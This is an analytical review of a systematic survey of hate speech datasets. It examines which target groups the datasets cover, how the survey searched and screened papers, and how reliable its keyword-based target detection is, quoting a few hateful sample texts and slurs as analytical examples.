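# "The Unseen Targets of Hate": a systematic review of whom hate speech datasets cover

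## The review and how it collected hate speech datasets

*The Unseen Targets of Hate*, by Yu, Sen and colleagues (2025), is a systematic review of hate speech datasets, which are collections of online texts that people have labeled as hateful or not. Researchers use these datasets to train detectors, programs that help online platforms moderate posts by sorting hateful ones from harmless ones. The authors gathered 341 papers that introduced 492 datasets and recorded which groups each paper treats as targets of hate. They found that the datasets cover race, gender and religion heavily but age and body image very little. For 15 widely used datasets, they also checked which groups the texts themselves mention.

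### How a detector learns

Nearly all systems for detecting online abuse depend on a training dataset, as Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) point out in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*. HatEval is a typical dataset, which Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) built for a public competition and describe in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*. It contains 19,600 tweets, 13,000 in English and 6,600 in Spanish. The organizers collected them by monitoring the accounts of likely victims, downloading the posting histories of known haters, and searching Twitter for common insults and keywords such as "migrant", "refugee" and "women". At least three crowd workers and two experts judged each tweet, and a majority vote among the crowd and the two experts decided its label.

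Each row of the resulting file has the text of a tweet and three digits. The first digit is 1 if the tweet is hateful, the second is 1 if it attacks an individual and 0 if it attacks a group, and the third is 1 if the tone is aggressive. One sample tweet expresses mock surprise that women are riding the subway when they should be at home making sandwiches. Its digits are 1, 0, 0, meaning that it is hateful, attacks a group, and is not aggressive.

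A detector of this kind learns from labeled examples rather than from a written rule for what hate is. Training software turns each tweet into a list of numbers and adjusts a formula until its output matches the labels as often as possible. For instance, the team with the best English result in the competition converted the tweets with a ready-made sentence encoder from Google, then fitted a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the boundary that best separates the hateful examples from the rest. The detector classifies a new tweet by which side of the boundary it falls on, so it can recognize only hate that resembles the examples.

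The target of a hateful text is the group or person its author aims it at. The HatEval dataset covers two targets, with 10,509 tweets about women and 9,091 about immigrants. Its annotators were to label a tweet 1 only if it expressed hate against one of these groups. Under that rule, a tweet that attacked only disabled people would get a 0, the same label as a tweet with no hate in it. A detector trained on such a dataset may therefore have no examples of the insults people use against other groups, or have a few that are mislabeled.

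Some of what a detector learns about hate against one group will carry over to others, since threats and swear words are much the same whoever the target is. Other hate is specific to its target. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), a survey of 135 datasets, gives the example of antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often contain no slurs but make coded accusations of global control. Training a detector on thousands of misogynistic tweets would do little to help it recognize those theories.

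Detectors have changed since 2019. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds now in use: neural text encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, commercial services such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool, and large language models prompted or fine-tuned to act as classifiers. A prompted language model has already learned a good deal about insults from its general training, so it depends less on any one hate speech dataset. Developers still need labeled examples to fine-tune and test such a model. Zhang and colleagues report that performance remains uneven across groups, which they attribute partly to the limited coverage of existing training data.

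### Definition, questions and authors

Researchers and lawyers have no agreed definition of hate speech. Yu and colleagues use "hateful communication" as an umbrella term for any expression, in words or images, that denigrates people "on the basis of (alleged) membership in a social group". Such a group can be defined by, for example, race, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, or physical or mental disability. The word "alleged" extends the definition to people whom an attacker wrongly takes for members. The definition excludes purely personal insults, although a text alone may not show whether an insult is purely personal. For example, Vidgen and Derczynski note that female politicians may receive extra abuse because they are women, even when no message refers to their sex.

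The review includes a wider range of datasets than its definition suggests. Only 28% of them are about hate speech by that name, and the rest deal with cyberbullying, offensive language, abuse, toxicity and similar topics. This matters when a dataset names no target group, because the makers of a cyberbullying dataset, for example, may never have meant to study groups.

The authors set themselves three questions:

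- In which countries do the makers of these datasets work, which languages do they study, and how is the quality of the datasets changing?
- Which identities do the papers discuss as targets?
- Which identities do the datasets contain as targets, even where the papers never mention them?

Zehui Yu of GESIS, a German social science institute, is the first and corresponding author. The other seven, in alphabetical order, are Dennis Assenmacher, Christina Dahn, Leon Fröhling, Debora Nozza, Mattia Samory, Indira Sen and Claudia Wagner. The paper has no statement of who did what, so its findings can only be credited to the group. The peer-reviewed journal *Social Science Computer Review* published the paper online in June 2024 and in its October 2025 issue. The authors have released their annotated table of papers and the scripts for their figures.

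Nozza, who works at Bocconi University in Milan, is also one of HatEval's eight authors, and HatEval is among the 15 datasets that the review examines closely. This is an overlap of interest, but there is no sign that it led to leniency, since the review lists HatEval among the datasets in which targets from their creators' own definition are scarce or absent.

### What earlier reviews had done

Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 publicly available datasets released between 2016 and 2020. They compared languages, platforms, sizes and labeling schemes, and found that 25 of the datasets included English and 39 drew on Twitter. They also started hatespeechdata.com, an online catalogue of hate speech datasets. By Wang and colleagues' count, Poletto and colleagues' 2021 review covered 64 datasets along five dimensions. One dimension was topical focus, such as misogyny or homophobia, which is close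 to, but not the same as, a record of the groups targeted.

The suspicion that some targets get most of the attention is even older. A 2018 survey by Fortuna and Nunes, as summarized by Vidgen and Derczynski, found that most papers studied hate speech without specifying a target, and that racism and sexism were the most common topics among those that did. But the survey counted publications, and several publications can use the same dataset.

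Yu and colleagues reviewed nearly eight times as many datasets as Vidgen and Derczynski, partly because they included datasets that had not been released. Only about half of the datasets they counted were available. Their more original contribution was to track the targets of hate from the definition in a dataset's paper to its labeling scheme and, for 15 datasets, to its texts.

### The search

"The Unseen Targets of Hate" followed PRISMA, a standard set of guidelines for systematic reviews, and searched three academic databases: Scopus for all disciplines, the ACM Digital Library for computer science, and the ACL Anthology for computational linguistics. The search query had four parts, and a paper had to match at least one term in each.

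| Part of the query | Examples of search terms |
|---|---|
| Topic | hate\*, toxic\*, harass\*, bully\*, troll\*, dehuman\*, "personal attack" |
| Content | speech\*, language\*, text\*, tweet\* |
| Dataset | dataset\*, corpus, corpora |
| Source | "social media", online, internet, forum |

The asterisk stands for any ending. The authors dropped the source part of the query in Scopus because adding it drastically increased the number of results. This is odd, since adding a condition should never increase the number of results, and the paper doesn't explain it. The harm is small, because a looser query returns more irrelevant papers to weed out but doesn't lose any relevant ones.

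The topic terms matter more for a study of targets. They are all general, and none refers to a particular prejudice such as racism, sexism, misogyny or antisemitism. The search would therefore have missed a paper that presented a corpus of misogynistic tweets but used none of the general words. Taken literally, the terms also match "hateful" and "abusive" but not "hatred" and "abuse". Still, the choice of general terms is defensible. Wang and colleagues left "racism" and "sexism" out of their own search to avoid biasing it toward particular kinds of hate, and papers that avoid every general term are probably rare.

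As a check, the authors compared their results with the catalogue at hatespeechdata.com. Their sample already included almost every paper listed there, and they added the three missing ones by hand. This is good evidence that the search worked, but both collections are likely to have missed some of the same papers, because Vidgen and Derczynski had filled the catalogue's first edition by searching two of the same databases with much the same keywords.

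Yu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They searched three databases, which do not hold every paper, whereas Vidgen and Derczynski had also searched a preprint server. They kept only papers written in English, which excluded conferences held in other languages. Datasets in other languages could still enter if their makers had described them in English, and the sample includes 49 languages, but the review misses work published only in, say, Portuguese or Japanese. The dominance of English in its results is therefore partly due to how it searched.

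The search took place in early 2022 and covered papers published up to March of that year, before language models became a common way to produce hate speech data. In early 2025, Wang and colleagues still found that only 10 of their 135 datasets were written in-house or synthesized. Language models have since been used on a larger scale. For PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues had eight models write texts on 34 identity groups, which yielded 791,000 labeled texts, and selected a training set of 67,000 balanced across groups. Dataset makers who can generate examples for any group have less reason to leave gaps. The review covers little of this kind of data, partly because of its date and partly because it required datasets to contain texts collected from online sources.

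Researchers still use older datasets, however. Zhang and colleagues test their detectors on a collection of tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, one of the 15 datasets in the review.

### From 2,533 papers to 341

The queries returned 2,533 papers. Three researchers with a background in computational social science screened them, by title and then by abstract, against three criteria:

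- **Topic.** The paper had to deal with hateful communication online, including subtle forms such as benevolent sexism. Work on misinformation, spam or fake news was out.
- **New data.** It had to introduce at least one new or adapted dataset containing text. Reusing a public dataset counted only if the authors had added something, such as fresh labels.
- **Computation.** It had to mention computational methods such as machine learning. This removed surveys, experiments and small studies in which people analyzed the posts by hand.

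Papers whose titles did not settle the question went on to the next round, where their abstracts had to meet all three criteria. The authors acknowledge that by excluding every paper whose abstract did not mention a new dataset, they will have missed some in which a dataset was a by-product, such as papers that mainly present a new detector.

Before each round the screeners did a trial run, and the team required a Cohen's kappa above 0.8. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

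$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two screeners each keep 20 papers out of 100. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 68, mostly by rejecting the same ones. To reach the required kappa of 0.8, they must agree on about 94. When the review's screeners disagreed, they discussed the case and brought in the other authors if necessary.

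The review's final set contained 341 papers. Of these, 261 introduced a single dataset and 80 introduced two or more, for a total of 492 datasets. Most of the review's results are shares of datasets, so a team that applied one definition to five languages may count five times. The 80 papers with multiple datasets account for 231 datasets, or 47% of the total.

### Three kinds of target

Three annotators read the full text of the papers and filled in a large form for each, with entries for the authors' countries, the language and source of the data, the labeling procedure and the targets. They adapted their target categories from a list ElSherief and colleagues published in 2018, and ended up with 11: age, body image, class, disability, gender, nationality, organizations and institutions, political affiliation, race, religion and sexuality. They put any other targets, such as celebrities or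 students, under "other". The categories are broad. For example, hatred of Muslims and of Christians both count as religion, so a dataset can cover religion and still contain nothing about a particular faith.

Yu and colleagues then distinguish three ways in which a target can be part of a dataset.

A *conceptualized* target is one that a dataset's makers name when they define what they are measuring. For example, Taradhita and Darma Putra define hate speech in their Indonesian dataset as insults based on ethnicity, race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or class, so each of these is a conceptualized target. A definition that refers only to attacks on people's "characteristics" has no conceptualized target.

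A target is *operationalized* if the dataset's makers took some concrete step to address it, such as giving it its own label, mentioning it in the instructions to annotators, using a list of gender words to search for posts, or choosing sources where hate against that group is common.

A *detected* target is one that the texts mention, whether or not the dataset's makers intended to cover it. The authors searched for these mentions only in the 15 datasets, using a dictionary of identity terms and slurs.

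The paper illustrates how a dataset's definition, labeling scheme and posts can cover different targets. A researcher defines hateful communication as hate based on race, gender or religion, but the labeling scheme captures only hate based on gender. The collected posts also contain attacks on people for their politics, which neither the definition nor the scheme includes. Somebody who chose this dataset for its definition would expect a detector trained on it to protect religious groups, but its labels don't cover hate based on religion.

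The review's annotators found it hard to tell conceptualized targets from operationalized ones. A 2012 paper by Warner and Hirschberg, for example, mentions possible targets in the introduction, in the discussion of related work and elsewhere, and it is unclear which passage is the definition. Its labels are clear: anti-semitic, anti-black, anti-Asian, anti-woman, anti-muslim, anti-immigrant and other hate. Because the annotators partly disagreed on such cases, the authors merged the two kinds of target for the full sample of 341 papers. There, a dataset covers a group if its makers either named the group in their definition or did something to include it, a generous standard because a single word in a definition is enough. The authors kept the two kinds separate only for the 15 datasets, where three researchers labeled each paper independently and discussed their differences until they agreed.

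## Which groups the datasets cover and which they neglect

### Counts by target

Of the 492 datasets, 314 (64%) cover at least one specific target group, and the other 178 treat hate or abuse as a general phenomenon. Yu and colleagues give counts for the most common targets:

| Target category | Datasets | Share of all 492 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 188 | 38% |
| Gender | 172 | 35% |
| Religion | 158 | 32% |
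| Sexuality | 110 | 22% |
| Political affiliation | 92 | 19% |
| Other (e.g. celebrities, students) | 103 | 21% |
| No specific target | 178 | 36% |

The rows add up to more than 492 because a dataset can cover several categories.

The remaining categories are age, body image, class, disability, nationality, and organizations and institutions. The review's text gives no counts for them, but each is at most 92, the count for political affiliation, the fifth most common identity. The review describes all of them except nationality as rare, though its lists of rare groups vary slightly between passages. Age is in every list and disability only in some, so disability is probably less neglected than age.

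These counts overstate coverage because they merge conceptualized and operationalized targets. A team that defined hate speech as attacks based on race, religion, disability or age, and then collected only racist tweets, would add one dataset to each of the four categories. Deliberate coverage of the rarely covered groups is therefore probably even thinner than the counts. The 178 datasets without a stated target may contain hate against any of these groups, but a developer couldn't tell from the papers which groups.

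The categories are so broad that the counts don't show how many of the 158 datasets on religion, if any, are about Muslims. They also don't show whether a dataset on race and gender includes attacks on Black women, for example, or only racist posts about men and sexist posts about white women. Yu and colleagues found few datasets that deal explicitly with people attacked for several identities at once, and they call this a shortage.

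### Where the datasets come from

The most common language is English, with 298 datasets (61%), followed by Arabic (37), Spanish (29) and Russian (25). Researchers at US institutions helped make 135 datasets, and researchers in India and in the United Kingdom each helped make 57. Even in countries where English is not an official language, researchers work on English more than on any other language. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because tools for processing English are easy to get and more people will use an English dataset.

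Twitter is a source for 272 datasets (55%), followed by YouTube with 54 and Facebook with 50. This reliance on Twitter may contribute to the gaps in targets. Insults about people's bodies, for example, are probably more common under photos than in arguments on Twitter, but only 16 datasets draw on Instagram.

Only 230 of the datasets, or 47%, are available, either openly or on request. Another 21 are described as available, but their links were wrong or expired. At that rate, a developer could expect to obtain about half of the datasets that cover a neglected group.

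Despite these gaps, Yu and colleagues report a positive trend. Researchers in only 9 countries had contributed datasets before 2017, compared with 59 by 2022. The share of datasets made by teams from more than one country rose from 17% to 25%. Datasets also became more likely to cover several targets, including ones other than race, gender and religion.

Part of this trend comes from growth in the number of datasets. The sample has only 23 datasets from before 2017 and 469 from later, and 23 datasets could hardly have come from 59 countries. The 17% for international teams is only four of those 23. The change in languages is better evidence that the field has diversified, because almost all the early datasets were in English. Since 2018, almost as many datasets have appeared each year in all the languages outside the top five combined as in English.

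*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also found a shift away from English. It examined 75 available hate speech datasets in eight widely spoken languages. All of those that existed in 2016 were in English, but by 2023 only 39% were. Yu and colleagues' review found a much higher share, 61%, even though it covers 49 languages. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Yu and colleagues accepted only papers written in English and stopped in March 2022, while Tonneau and colleagues ran a separate web search for each language and included later datasets.

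### Targets by language and country

Yu and colleagues found that race is the most common target in English, German, Portuguese and Italian datasets, gender in Spanish, French and mixed Hindi-English ones, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian ones. Outside English, these rankings are based on few datasets, such as 22 for French and 20 for German, so a single team that released several could change them.

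Yu and colleagues write that Islamophobia is a major focus in the Muslim-majority countries where people speak Arabic, Turkish, Bengali and Urdu. Their counts, which group hatred of every faith into one category, can't support this. Datasets from these countries might equally deal with hatred between Muslim denominations or hatred of religious minorities.

The differences between languages matter when developers combine datasets. Suppose a developer trains one detector on Spanish posts that mostly attack women and Arabic posts that mostly attack religious groups. The merged dataset contains little religious hate in Spanish and little misogyny in Arabic, although it appears to cover both targets in both languages. Translating posts is a promising way to get training data for a language that has little, but the translated posts still attack the original targets.

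Two countries that share a language can differ in whom people attack. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of the Fulani, an ethnic group that is an important target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain. A detector for Nigeria trained on American tweets would have few examples of anti-Fulani hate to learn from, if any. Words can also differ in meaning between countries, as with "Paki", which is a slur in Britain but a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan.

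To find out which countries the datasets represent, Tonneau and colleagues inferred where the people who posted the tweets live, using location tags and user profiles. The English tweets came mostly from the United States and Britain, the Spanish ones from Chile and Spain, and the Arabic ones from Jordan. Jordan leads largely because the makers of one big dataset deliberately sampled users there. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Colombia were among the countries with far too few tweets for their number of speakers. The evidence is weakest for English, where the researchers could infer the user's location for only 8% of posts, compared with 52% for Arabic.

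None of the English datasets reports both where its texts come from and where its annotators live. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets report both, and in those the two locations at least partly match. In one widely used English dataset, 48% of the crowd workers who labeled the tweets were from Venezuela.

### Comparison with a random day on Twitter

A count of datasets shows how much attention researchers have given a group, but not how many texts they have labeled. For instance, an earlier survey by Tonneau, Liu and colleagues found seven Spanish datasets and six Turkish ones, but the collections they used to test detectors in *HATEDAY* (2024) contain 34,811 labeled texts in Spanish and 115,408 in Turkish.

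A count also doesn't measure how often people attack the group online, and the datasets themselves often can't be used to measure this. Of the 170 datasets for which Yu and colleagues found a stated collection procedure, 57 used at least some random sampling, but 52 relied on lists of keywords, and the choice of keywords largely determines which targets turn up. HateDay, the dataset that Tonneau and colleagues introduce in the same paper, avoids this problem by drawing its 240,000 tweets at random from all those posted on September 21, 2022. It has 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labeled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral and noted whom the hateful ones attacked.

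On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The most common targets were political, racial and gender groups, but the mix varied widely. Political groups were the target of 66% of the hate in German but none in Arabic. In India, 41% of the hate targeted religious groups, mostly Muslims, while in Kenya none did. Hate based on age, disability, class, caste or occupation was so rare that the researchers put it all under "Other".

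They then compared these shares with the targets of existing datasets, using Yu and colleagues' counts for the eight languages and their own small survey for India, Nigeria and Kenya. In two thirds of the 12 samples, political hate made up a larger share of hateful tweets than of datasets. Gender was often understudied too, but less so, while religion was overstudied relative to its share of hateful tweets. By this standard, political affiliation is a more neglected target than age or disability, even though 92 datasets cover it.

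Whether this is a real gap depends on what counts as hate speech. HateDay's annotators would label a tweet that calls Green politicians vermin as hateful. Many definitions don't mention politics. The United Nations definition, which Tonneau and colleagues used in their earlier survey, lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, color, descent, gender and "other identity factor". Some dataset makers probably left out political insults on purpose, to avoid training a detector that censors political criticism.

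Tonneau and colleagues also ran existing detectors on HateDay. They measured average precision, which summarizes how well a detector ranks hateful posts above harmless ones, with 100% for a perfect ranking. The detectors averaged 9.4% on the random tweets and 40% on academic datasets. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because a detector that ranked posts at random would score about the percentage of posts that are hateful. That percentage is 0.7% in HateDay and much higher in most academic datasets, partly because many of their makers search for hateful posts. The rest of the gap has several causes, such as detectors misclassifying ordinary swearing as hate.

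A mismatch between the targets in datasets and the targets of real hate seems to be one reason detectors do worse in some languages and countries. Detectors did better where the two were more similar (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labeled texts had no significant relationship with performance. This is the best evidence in these studies that coverage of targets matters, but it is a correlation across 12 samples, each with only 31 to 430 hateful tweets, and languages and countries differ in many other ways that could affect a detector.

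### Does rarity justify thin coverage?

Labeling is expensive, so it may seem sensible to focus on the most common kinds of hate. A platform that wants to remove as many hateful posts as possible would gain more from detecting political or racist hate better than from detecting hate against disabled people better.

One problem with this argument is that HateDay is too small to measure how rare the rare kinds of hate are. Its 240,000 tweets include roughly 1,700 hateful ones. If 1% of those attacked people for their age, that would be 17 tweets across 12 samples. All the tweets in the dataset also come from one day on one platform. And annotators may undercount hate against some groups, since they could easily label a tweet that uses a disability slur against a politician as "offensive" or as political hate.

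A small share of all hate can also be a heavy burden on a small group. Suppose one group is 1% of the population and receives 2% of the hate, while another is 50% of the population and receives 30%. The smaller group then receives more than three times as much hate per person. A platform that wants to protect each user equally has reason to cover both groups.

The strongest reason to cover rare targets deliberately is that random sampling finds too few examples of them. If 0.7% of tweets were hateful and 1% of those attacked people for their age, annotators would have to read about 14 million randomly sampled tweets to find 1,000 examples. Rarity is a good reason to make fewer datasets about a group, but not to make almost none, because a detector needs some minimum number of examples of each kind of hate. One more dataset on age would probably be more useful than a 189th on race.

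The case for more coverage is weaker for organizations and institutions. Many attacks on a police force or a news channel are criticism of what it does, and a detector trained to flag them could suppress legitimate complaints.

### Newer datasets for neglected groups

Since Yu and colleagues finished their search in 2022, researchers have begun to fill some of the gaps. Earlier datasets had treated disability only in general terms. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit, along with the sentences around them. Nine annotators took a training session on the history of prejudice against autistic people, and each sentence was then labeled by three of them. One training example was "At least I am not autistic", which contains no slur but implies that autism is shameful.

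The majority labeled 242 sentences (10%) as ableist, meaning that the sentences demean disabled people. Agreement was low (kappa 0.25). A phrase that is demeaning from a stranger may be an autistic person's description of their own life, and the surrounding sentences don't always show which it is. With so few ableist examples and so much disagreement, the dataset is more useful for studying hard cases than as the only training data for a detector.

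The human annotations in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) include labels, explanations of what is wrong with a sentence, and suggested corrections. They are meant to reflect what disabled people could reasonably consider ableist. The researchers used generative AI to help combine the participants' answers, which they acknowledge is a trade-off in a baseline that is supposed to be human.

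For class, *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025) introduces DRAX, the first dataset labeled by hand for aporophobia, or hostility toward poor people. It has 1,816 English tweets from five world regions. The researchers used topic modeling, which groups texts by the words they share, to find tweets likely to be relevant, and drew extra ones from Africa, South Asia and Oceania. Their labels separate tweets that express contempt for the poor from tweets that report or criticize it. This distinction is useful because Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors often flag posts that merely quote hate.

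The largest of the new datasets, *ChildGuard* (Kashyap, Azeez and colleagues, 2025), is about age. It contains 351,877 texts from X, Reddit and YouTube and labels 65,799 of them as hate speech against children. It also assigns age groups, from under 11 to 17, but doesn't cover hate against older people.

ChildGuard warrants caution. Three of its authors labeled 469,910 texts in about four weeks, with two people labeling each text, which comes to about 11,000 texts per person per day, working every day. The age groups rely on keywords, such as "diaper" for younger children and "teenager" for teens. The paper's examples of hateful terms include "childish", which people mostly use about adults. Its figures also conflict. In one place, 65,799 texts are given as 19% of the dataset, but a table puts explicit hate at 25% and implicit hate at another 13%.

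Body image has gained the least coverage. *BanTH* (2024), a dataset of Bengali written in Latin letters, has a label for body shaming, with "Why is your stomach so big?" as an example. The label also includes mockery of physical disabilities, so a detector trained on it can't distinguish the two. *Unfiltered* (2025) studies how teenagers discuss body image, including how they shame other people's bodies, in private Instagram messages, which datasets of public posts exclude. It wasn't designed to train detectors.

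## Whether datasets contain the targets their authors name

The paper describing a dataset can name a group that the dataset's texts hardly mention, or leave out a group that they often attack. Yu and colleagues compared the papers and texts of 15 widely cited datasets to find out how common this is.

### The sample

The 15 datasets are a convenience sample, meaning that Yu and colleagues picked them because they were easy to get, not at random. They come from a collection by Risch, Schmidt and Krestel, whose program, described in *Data Integration for Toxic Comment Classification* (2021), downloads more than 40 datasets and converts them to one format. All 15 date from 2016 to 2019 and most consist of tweets, so they may not be typical of newer datasets or those from other platforms. Yu and colleagues call the subset "an adequate representation" but also ask for a check on a larger sample.

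Yu and colleagues describe all 15 datasets as English, but one is German. It comes from *Detecting Offensive Statements towards Foreigners in Social Media*, for which Bretschneider and Peters (2017) collected comments from three German Facebook pages, including that of the anti-Islam group Pegida. Risch and colleagues also list the dataset as German. The error matters because Yu and colleagues searched the texts for English words.

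### Definitions and labels

For the first comparison, three researchers relied only on a close reading of the papers, recording which targets each paper conceptualized (named in its definition) and which it operationalized (built into how the dataset was made).

| | Operationalized | Not operationalized |
|---|---|---|
| **Conceptualized** | 3 | 7 |
| **Not conceptualized** | 2 | 3 |

Of the ten datasets whose definitions name targets, only three label exactly those targets, and seven have no labels for them. In many of these seven, the instructions to annotators listed the targets, but the annotators only had to decide whether a text was hateful. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because recording whom a text attacks takes extra time and money, and because most benchmarks and competitions require only a yes-or-no answer. Counts by Wang and colleagues fit the second reason. Of their 135 datasets,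 34 have only a yes-or-no label, and another 43 start with a yes-or-no question before finer ones.

Borrowed definitions may be a third reason. Their survey found that the makers of 71 of the 135 datasets adopted a definition from earlier work. A team that does this also takes over the definition's list of groups, whether or not it plans to study them all.

Two datasets operationalize more targets than they conceptualize, because their creators added targets later. Bretschneider and Peters set out to study hostility toward foreigners, but while coding the comments they found that many attacked the German government or the press, so they added categories for these. The remaining three datasets neither conceptualize nor operationalize specific targets, since they deal with general abuse or toxicity.

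The figure of seven depends on a strict reading of "operationalized", which in this table seems to mean "gave the target its own label". The review's own definition also accepts annotation instructions and search words. The makers of HatEval used both for women and immigrants, yet Yu and colleagues count HatEval among the datasets that did not operationalize their targets. Under the broader definition, HatEval and probably others of the seven would move to another cell.

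### The keyword dictionary

For the second comparison, the authors searched the texts with a dictionary derived from Hatebase, a website where users submit and categorize hateful terms. To find explicit hate in tweets aimed at a particular account, ElSherief, Nilizadeh and colleagues, in *Peer to Peer Hate* (2018), had started with more than 750 Hatebase terms and kept the 51 most indicative of hate speech, dropping ambiguous ones such as "pancake".

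Yu and colleagues extended this list to cover their 11 categories. They took terms for age and body image from two papers, one about hate related to Covid-19, and terms for political affiliation and organizations from a third. The final dictionary has several hundred entries and includes both slurs and neutral words such as "women", "muslims" and "police officer".

A program converts each text to lowercase, deletes punctuation, digits and very common words, and splits the rest into single words and pairs of neighboring words. If any of these is in the dictionary, the text counts toward that term's category. The reported results cover only texts that the dataset's makers had labeled as hateful.

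Suppose a team collects 1,000 hateful posts and defines hate speech as attacks based on race, gender or disability. Its annotators label each post "racist", "sexist" or "other hate", so the team has conceptualized three targets but operationalized only race and gender. A keyword search of the posts then finds race terms in 350, gender terms in 280, political terms in 110, disability terms in 10, and no listed term in the other 250. Race and gender are therefore present at all three levels, in the definition, the labels and the posts. Disability is in the definition but has no label of its own and appears in only 1% of the posts, while political affiliation appears in 11% although the team never named it as a target.

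### What the search found

In the real datasets whose makers named targets, each category they had not named accounted for between 1% and 16% of hateful texts. The 16% is for political terms in Gao and Huang's dataset of comments on news articles, and represents only about 70 comments. Yu and colleagues describe this figure in one place as a share of all hateful texts and in another as a share of those with a detected target. Their own numbers fit the first description. The share of comments with a detected target would be about 30%, because the search found no target in 46% of the hateful comments.

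The three datasets without named targets cover groups unevenly, with shares from 1% to 33%. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, 33% of the hateful tweets contain race terms, 23% contain gender terms, and only 2% contain religious terms.

How the makers collected their texts explains some of these differences. Wulczyn and colleagues sampled Wikipedia comments at least partly at random, and their dataset has small shares of almost every category. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter with a list of keywords, and the review's search detected only gender and political affiliation in their dataset. Risch and colleagues describe a more extreme case outside the 15 datasets. Zhang and colleagues collected tweets with words such as "muslim" and "refugee" and hashtags such as #banislam. Every hateful tweet in that dataset contains at least one of the search terms, so a detector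 may learn the terms instead of the hate. However, keyword searches leave annotators with far fewer harmless posts to read.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that datasets match their descriptions better when their makers operationalized the targets. They cite Jha and Mamidi's dataset of tweets about sexism, a dataset by Ousidhoum and colleagues, and apparently Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The table compares these three with four others. A dash means the review gives no share.

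| Dataset | Gender | Race | Political | Disability | No target found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and Mamidi | 60% | – | 4% | – | 36% |
| Ousidhoum and colleagues | 20% | 13% | 3% | 19% | 28% |
| Waseem and Hovy | 39% | – | 5% | – | 54% |
| HatEval | 42% | 2% | 8% | – | 29% |
| Gao and Huang | 6% | 6% | 16% | – | 46% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 23% | 33% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | 9% | 2% | 5% | 2% | 68% |

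The evidence for this conclusion is weak. HatEval is supposedly a poor match, but it has a larger share of gender terms than Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which is supposedly a good match. On average, the search found no target in 39% of hateful texts in the three well-matched datasets and 41% in the seven that name targets without labeling them.

Waseem and Hovy's dataset is an odd example of a good match, because it has labels for both sexism and racism but the search found almost no race terms in it. One possible reason is that Risch and colleagues' program downloads most tweets again using their ID numbers, so any that users or Twitter had deleted are missing. Hateful tweets make up 32% of the original dataset but only 26% of the copy in the review. Either many of the racist tweets had been deleted or the keywords missed them.

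### Errors in the dictionary

This kind of search can detect targets that are not there (low precision) or miss targets that are (low recall). To check precision, the authors read 33 texts in which the search had detected a target, three for each category. The detected target was present in 21 of them, or 64%. The authors report a "macro-average precision" of 68%, the average of the 11 categories' rates. With three texts in every category, that average should also be 64%, and they do not explain the difference. The sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 78%.

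Yu and colleagues did not measure recall, but two of their datasets give a rough idea of it. All of Jha and Mamidi's tweets are sexist, yet the search found gender terms in only about 60%. In Bretschneider and Peters's dataset, annotators found that foreigners were the target of 24% to 77% of the offensive statements, depending on the Facebook page, but the search found nationality terms in 1% of the texts. This comparison is rough because the review treats all the comments as hateful, while the annotators marked only about one in nine as offensive. Still, an English dictionary will miss most German insults. The political terms it found, in 11% of the texts, may be words such as "Nazi" and "Antifa", which are the same in both languages.

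Some of the gaps are in the word lists. The dictionary has "illegal immigrants" but not "immigrant", "migrant" or "refugee", which are the obvious words to look for in HatEval. Its disability terms are all slurs, so it misses a post that mocks "blind people". The search covers only single words and pairs, so it can't find the dictionary's three-word phrases, such as "trailer park trash".

Even a correct match shows only that a text mentions a group. A post that accuses immigrants of threatening "our women" counts as targeting gender, although it attacks immigrants. Silva, Mondal and colleagues used a stricter method in an earlier paper, *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (2016). They looked for sentences built like "I really hate black people", which leave little doubt about the target. Most hateful posts are less direct, so this method has higher precision but much lower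 recall.

The dictionary's categories can also make a dataset seem to miss its stated target when it doesn't. "Feminist" counts as political, while "feminazi" counts as gender. A sexism dataset that contains attacks on feminists can therefore appear to have an unplanned political target, which may explain the 4% and 5% political shares in the datasets of Jha and Mamidi and of Waseem and Hovy. Yu and colleagues warn that a detector meant to find hate against women might in practice flag opposition to left-wing ideology. That could happen, but matches on "feminist" are poor evidence for it. Other terms belong to two categories, such as "libtard", an insult for liberals that counts as both political and disability.

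The results for age and body image are close to useless. The authors found low agreement between the dictionary and their own reading for both categories, but kept them to draw attention to the difficulty and to the lack of datasets. The age list includes "kids", "hitler" and "boomerremover", a slang word for Covid-19 that can't occur in datasets from 2019 or earlier. The body image list has "pig" and "whale" but not "fat" or "ugly".

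Errors like these could change the results for the invented dataset considerably. Suppose the team reads the 110 posts with political terms and finds that 60 insult women as "feminists", 20 only call somebody a racist, and just 30 attack people for their politics. The share for politics, the unplanned target, then falls from 11% to 3%. If the team also finds 40 posts mocking disabled people among the 250 without a match, the share for disability rises from 1% to as much as 5%.

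None of this affects the two-by-two table, which comes from reading the papers. It is also safe to conclude that many datasets contain targets their makers never named, since Bretschneider and Peters found the same thing by hand. The contrast between race and religion in Davidson and colleagues' tweets is so large that it is probably real. The exact range of 1% to 16% is not reliable, and errors alone could produce a share of a few percent. The search also can't show whether hate about age or body image is rare in these texts. The evidence that researchers neglect those two targets comes from counting the targets that papers name.

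### From the definition to the detector

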